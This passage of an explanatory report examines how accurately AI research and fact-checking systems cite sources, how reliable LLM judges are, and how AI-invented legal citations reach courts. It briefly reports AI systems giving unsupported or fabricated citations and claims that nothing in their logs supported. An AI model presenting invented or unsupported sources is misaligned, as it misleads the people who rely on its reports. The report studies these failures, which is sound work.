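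Each model appears to have answered only about 30 of the test's 130 questions, because every model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of 1/30.

Several design choices probably lower the scores. For example, the judge had to mark a citation as unsupported when unsure, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims contradicted their sources or were false.

The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a report says in three sentences that the Harwick plant opened in 1974, employs 400 people and cut its emissions by 8%, with a link to the regulator's emissions table after the last one. The program would test all three sentences against the table, and the first two would fail. Those two do lack support, but the report's mistake was leaving them uncited rather than giving them a misleading citation.

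Sentences with two citations raise a similar problem, because the judge compared them with each cited page separately. If a sentence gives both the company's 30% and the regulator's 8% and cites a page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations could fail.

### How reliable is the judge?

Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't name the model or report how often it agreed with people. Some of the same researchers later tested eight possible judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They used 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors, and a person reviewed every label. In one pair, the cited textbook page was relevant but didn't support the claim, because the claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and the textbook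 defines it as infinite.

The judges' F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18% of the claims supported. Judges with similar scores made different kinds of mistakes. Some accepted too many citations and others rejected too many, so an audit's result can depend on which judge its designers choose.

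Automated checkers catch clear-cut citation errors more easily than they judge partial support. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an automated auditor that, in three repetitions, found every citation the researchers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper and flagged none of the correct ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automated verifiers are inconsistent and disagree with one another about what counts as support.

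### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches and page downloads. The table gives the share of citations that supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
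| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Citation support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, although at least 92% of links still worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The 42% drop in the paper's summary is the average of these two declines and means 42 percentage points.

The direction is consistent, but the size of GPT-5.4's fall depends heavily on the first and last rows. Between 10 and 100 calls, its score fell by only nine points. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. GPT-5.4's results would fit, for example, 11 supported citations out of 14 with two calls and 20 out of 120 with 150 calls. With those counts, the longer search would have produced almost twice as many supported citations, but also 100 unsupported ones instead of three.

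Onweller and colleagues think that models confuse facts when they have to combine many pages. The scoring rules may also explain part of the fall, because a report based on more pages probably has more sentences that draw on several sources. Tracing failed citations to the agent responsible, as Hirsch and colleagues did, could help separate these explanations.

More searching doesn't have to lower citation accuracy. PTAH, the system that writes illustrated reports, searched more and cited more accurately with its verifier than without it. A system can search widely and still check each sentence against its cited page before releasing the report.

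### Claims that cite videos

Video citations are harder to check, because readers may have to watch an hour of footage to find one statement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about medical, economic and general questions, each citing one YouTube video. Three language models compared the claims with the videos' transcripts, titles and descriptions.

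GPT-5.2 flagged 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 3.7% to 6.5%. Most of the claims GPT-5.2 flagged overstated the video's content, whereas the other two models mainly flagged details that weren't in the video, such as an exact date. Direct contradictions were less common. An added date or percentage can make a claim sound better sourced, so readers are unlikely to suspect it.

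On two samples of about 100 claims, each judge agreed with human annotators between 80% and 95% of the time. But the transcripts leave out anything that appears only on screen. In a sample chosen so that half the claims had been judged unsupported, a judge that was also given the video accepted 63% of them all. This suggests that the video supported about a quarter of the claims that had been judged unsupported.

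These failure rates are much lower than those in *Cited but Not Verified*, and the design probably explains some of the difference. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello excluded claims with more than one citation and gave the judges the surrounding text to show what words like "it" referred to.

### Why the figures differ so much

In *DeepResearch Bench*, four research agents had citation accuracy of 78% to 90%. Research systems had citation scores of 42% to 65% in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, but the two benchmarks measure different things.

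Du and colleagues calculate the share of cited statements that the linked page supports, after removing repeated statements. *DRACO* uses criteria that experts wrote for each task, and its citation criteria cover whether the report cites the right primary documents. A report on Harwick that cited a newspaper for every sentence could score 100% on the first measure but lose marks on the second for not citing the regulator's table.

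The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 77% to 54%, but in *DRACO*, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on citations by 56% to 42%. In *DREAM* (2026), an agent running Opus 4.6 scored about 5% for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely cited anything.

Definitions of support also vary. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if the passage supports some key points of the statement. Under that rule, the regulator's table could pass as a citation for Harwick's 30% cut because it shows that emissions fell. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) avoids this by treating partial overstatement as a separate category.

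Scores also depend on whether researchers count statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, while 50% to 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported. Both can be true of one model. If an answer has ten statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, the chance that the whole answer is fully supported is only about 3%.

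Changing the judge can move scores by a similar amount. In *DRACO*, the leading system's overall score for the same reports was 50 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity made both the benchmark and that system, but the system ranked first with all three judges tested. A lenient judge probably doesn't explain the high scores in *DeepResearch Bench*. In a sample of 100 citations, its judge agreed with people on 96% of those they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

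Dead links may explain part of the gap. Rao and colleagues point out that *DeepResearch Bench* assumes the cited pages are available. If Gemini's 81% applies only to pages that loaded, and 18.5% of its links were dead, about 66% of its citations led to a page that supported the claim.

Differences in the tasks probably matter less when comparing *DeepResearch Bench* with *Cited but Not Verified*, because *Cited but Not Verified* took some of its questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. They matter more for *DRACO*, which started from difficult requests by Perplexity users, who had often disliked an earlier answer.

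Some of the spread reflects real differences between systems. *DeepResearch Bench* used the same tasks, judge and definition for every system, and citation accuracy still ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's search models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks have to account for settings, model versions and definitions. Scoring one set of reports under every definition would show how much each of these contributes to the spread.

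### When the page supports the claim but is wrong

Audits of source quality give only indirect evidence about this problem. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) summarises several audits of AI search. In one, about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. In another, 71% to 86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and topic. In a third, a detector labelled about 16% of cited pages as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes and an AI-written page can be accurate.

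None of these figures gives the share of supported claims that are false. To measure that, an auditor would have to check each claim against independent evidence, which takes much longer than reading one cited page.

### How much applies to current models?

Nearly all these figures describe models that their developers have since replaced. The reports in *DeepResearch Bench* date from April and May 2025, and Rao and colleagues used the same reports along with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The video audit covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models in *Cited but Not Verified* and *DRACO* are newer but have also been replaced.

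Two later tests cover newer models, although neither repeats the earlier audits. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives automated scores, from 0 to 1, for how faithfully answers to scientific questions followed their citations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.42.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how often models accompanied medical claims with exact quotations from a source. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them. This is encouraging because a program can easily check whether a quotation is genuine, but the score doesn't measure whether the quotation supports the claim. The score also depends on how far a quotation can be from a claim and still count. Allowing a greater distance raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 48% to 86% without any change to its answers.

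The closest evidence for the leading models of late 2026 is the audit of financial answers in *AgenticFinBench*, where GPT-6 Astra made many true claims that nothing in its log supported.

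## How do these systems perform on new claims and in professional work?

Most tests of fact-checking systems use claims that professionals have already checked. A system that searches for one of these claims may find the published fact-check and only have to copy its conclusion. The model may also have learned the answer in training, which would explain why, in a test described earlier, GPT-5.4 did so well without searching.

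Neither shortcut is available for new claims. On the day the Harwick company announces its 30% cut, a search will find the statement and perhaps the two reprints, but the regulator may not publish its figures for months. Sometimes the delay is much shorter. *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article from the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, gives the example of a rumour that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour later. A system that checked the rumour before then would correctly report that it had found no support.

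### RealTiCheck

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system for checking claims less than 24 hours old. The user enters a claim and can choose which news sites to search. A language model turns the claim into five questions, which are meant to also find information that might undermine it. RealTiCheck fetches the first ten search results for each question, splits the articles into short passages and checks whether each passage helps to judge the claim. It then combines the results and reports whether the evidence supports the claim. Kumar stresses that this is not a verdict on whether the claim is true.

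On existing benchmarks, RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.81, better than comparable earlier systems. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 5.9%, limiting it to relevant documents raised macro-F1 by 14.7%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%. A majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a threshold, such as requiring a quarter of the evidence to support the claim.

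These settings could cause problems in the Harwick example. The news filter would keep the two newspapers and exclude the regulator's table. Without the filter, three of the four documents support the 30% claim, so the claim would pass even a 75% threshold unless the system first removed the copies.

### Seven fact-checkers and 174 new claims

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims from the previous 24 hours. Two of them judged each claim using the evidence available at the time. The two disagreed on 47 claims (27%), and a third person then gave an opinion.

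| Claims | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 174, with a 25% threshold | F1 for "supported" | 0.83 |
| All 174, with a 75% threshold | Share of "supported" verdicts that matched the professionals' | 88% |
| The 127 on which the first two professionals agreed | F1 for "supported" | 0.87 |

The university's press release reported 87% agreement with the fact-checkers. Sprawdzam To points out that the release doesn't explain how the university calculated this, and that the closest figure in the paper is the F1 of 0.87, which covers only the 127 easier claims and isn't a rate of agreement.

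The system's "unsupported" verdicts were much less reliable than its "supported" ones. At one setting, the professionals agreed with 84% of the "supported" verdicts but only about 30% of the "unsupported" ones. Most "unsupported" verdicts were therefore false alarms, although the claims that received them were still about twice as likely to lack support as the others (30% compared with 16%).

If these rates both cover all 174 claims, the professionals found support for between 70% and 84% of them. A program that labelled every claim "supported" would then have an F1 between 0.82 and 0.91, so RealTiCheck's 0.83 is not impressive. Its macro-F1, which gives the "unsupported" label equal weight, could be no higher than about 0.7 at that setting, compared with 0.81 on the benchmarks.

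Some errors came from passages that matched only part of a claim. For example, an article may confirm that a protest took place without mentioning the number of protesters given in the claim. Splitting the claim into parts first should help.

Arya and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to the situation. A newsroom might set it high on an ordinary day, to avoid calling weak claims supported, and low during a major event, to find as many supported claims as possible. This advice concerns the "supported" label, which is the more reliable of the two. A newsroom that used the other label to find doubtful claims to investigate would get many false alarms.

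The test covered only English text and American sources. It also measured agreement with professionals on the day, so it doesn't show how many verdicts held up once more evidence appeared.

*LiveFC* (2024) describes a system that transcribes live debates and checks claims as people make them. The Danish fact-checking organisation Tjekdet trialled it during the European Parliament election in June 2024, and the system helped its fact-checkers catch important claims they would otherwise have missed.

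### Do evidence and explanations help people judge a verdict?

In most professional uses, a person decides whether to accept the system's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make this decision. They recruited 208 people online, without selecting for fact-checking experience, and showed each person eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

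Half of the AI verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and score. The last column below averages the rate at which people used correct verdicts and the rate at which they declined wrong ones.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Appropriate choices |
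|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 68% |
| Of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 70% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 69% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the AI. People found them helpful but still accepted more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts overall. The researchers had expected the explanations of certainty to reduce this over-reliance.

The certainty score did affect people's choices. They used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. But the researchers chose examples in which high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, so the score gave people no useful information. A score like this can help only if it is well calibrated.

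People relied most on the evidence, which they reported using in 68% of their decisions. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, where the evidence was on other sites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links to it. Putting the passages next to the verdict therefore seems to encourage people to read them, although the time limit and the payment for taking part may also have affected their behaviour.

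Explanations may have replaced some of that reading. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. Because every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions.

The researchers also left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

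The materials also illustrate the problem with old claims. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The first evidence document was apparently a published fact-check of a similar claim, so both the AI and the participants could read a professional's answer.

How much people trust a fact-checker is separate from how well they use it. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which 291 people saw simulated social media posts labelled as checked by AI or by humans. They trusted both about equally, but preferred AI for spotting warning signs in large numbers of posts and humans for piecing together evidence from several sources.

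### An agent that checked 82 photos overnight

Some practitioners already give AI most of the work. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built after eight years of work on automated fact-checkers. He adjusted it using a couple of hundred examples, then gave it 82 new photos from the social network X and let it run overnight.

One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, which didn't come out until June 2005. For another photo, of the actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original picture from a film set and matched the cars in the background.

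Caulfield was very impressed with the results, and the examples he published are good. But he doesn't report how many of the 82 checks contained errors, and nobody else scored them. Many of the checks also relied on older fact-checks, because the photos were copies or variations of ones that people had already investigated. He considers this normal, since professionals also reuse old work, but the agent's success on these photos may not carry over to new ones.

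The agent also couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark that some companies put in AI-generated images, so Caulfield checked a couple of the photos for it by hand. He writes that the output still "requires human validation", but he predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising AI that works through claims in batches.

Other organisations give AI a smaller role. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact makes software that finds claims worth checking, and says fact-checkers around the world use it to find, check and challenge them. In *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), members of the charity's AI team say they never ask a model whether a claim is true. TrueMedia, a project at Georgetown University, uses models to judge whether text is true and whether images are AI-generated, but promises in *Tools* that a human checks every decision a model makes.

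Full Fact's article is from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. RealTiCheck's results still support some caution about new claims. Caulfield's agent may well do better than RealTiCheck, but finding out would require a test in which professionals judge the same new photos without seeing the agent's answers.

### Invented cases in court

When legal professionals don't check AI output, false material can reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions in cases where AI produced false material, usually citations of rulings that don't exist. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, it held 2,184, including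 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

The total tripled in less than ten months, but more people may be using AI tools and judges may be looking harder for mistakes, so the increase doesn't mean that the tools became less accurate. The database leaves out any invented citation that no court noticed, and it includes some cases where Charlotin had to judge for himself whether AI was responsible.

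Experienced professionals are among those who have cited nonexistent cases. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post by guestposter, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who did so. The citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

Journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases by October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

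An invented ruling is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look it up in a legal database. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that general chatbots were the most common source of such errors. Specialist tools that retrieve real legal documents also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, though the tools may have improved since.

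Courts have started to require citation checks. UNC Law Library describes one US rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can rely on an AI system's approval to meet that requirement only if the system checked the citations correctly.

### Who answers for a verdict that a person has approved?

In legal work, the lawyer who files a document is responsible for checking it. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief that cited two cases that didn't exist. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked them properly, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't decide where the citations had come from, because lawyers have to verify them whether or not they use AI.

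The case also caused an error in a database of AI failures. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the database accurately recorded the lawyer's denial but still listed generative AI as the system involved. To catch the error, anyone approving the entry would have had to compare its category with the ruling as well as check the summary.

Making a person responsible doesn't guarantee that they will catch the errors. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones. Suppose a system produces 100 verdicts, 10 of them wrong, and its reviewers perform at those rates. They would approve about 66 correct verdicts and four wrong ones, and send the other 30 back for more research. About 5% of the approved verdicts would be wrong, compared with 10% before review. Professionals might do better than the participants, but reviewers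 might also become less careful if they rarely saw a mistake.

Reviewing also takes time. If Caulfield spent five minutes on each of his agent's 82 checks, he would need almost seven hours. That is much faster than doing the work by hand, since a single professional fact-check can take hours or days. But if an employer allowed only one hour for all 82, the reviewer would approve them with very little checking.

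Responsibility should therefore depend partly on who controlled the conditions for checking. A lawyer who files a brief could have looked up every case, so it is fair to hold her responsible for an invented one. A junior reviewer who has 40 seconds per claim and no access to the sources can't reasonably be the only one blamed, because the employer chose the workload and whoever set the system's threshold decided which claims would reach the reviewer.

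An approval would be more informative if the audit trail recorded what the reviewer had checked. For Harwick, a reader who sees only "approved by an editor" can't know whether the editor opened the regulator's table. The entry could instead read, "The editor compared both figures with the original documents and confirmed that the newspapers had reprinted the company's statement." A reader would then know that the editor had opened the table but hadn't checked whether the company and the regulator had measured the same emissions.
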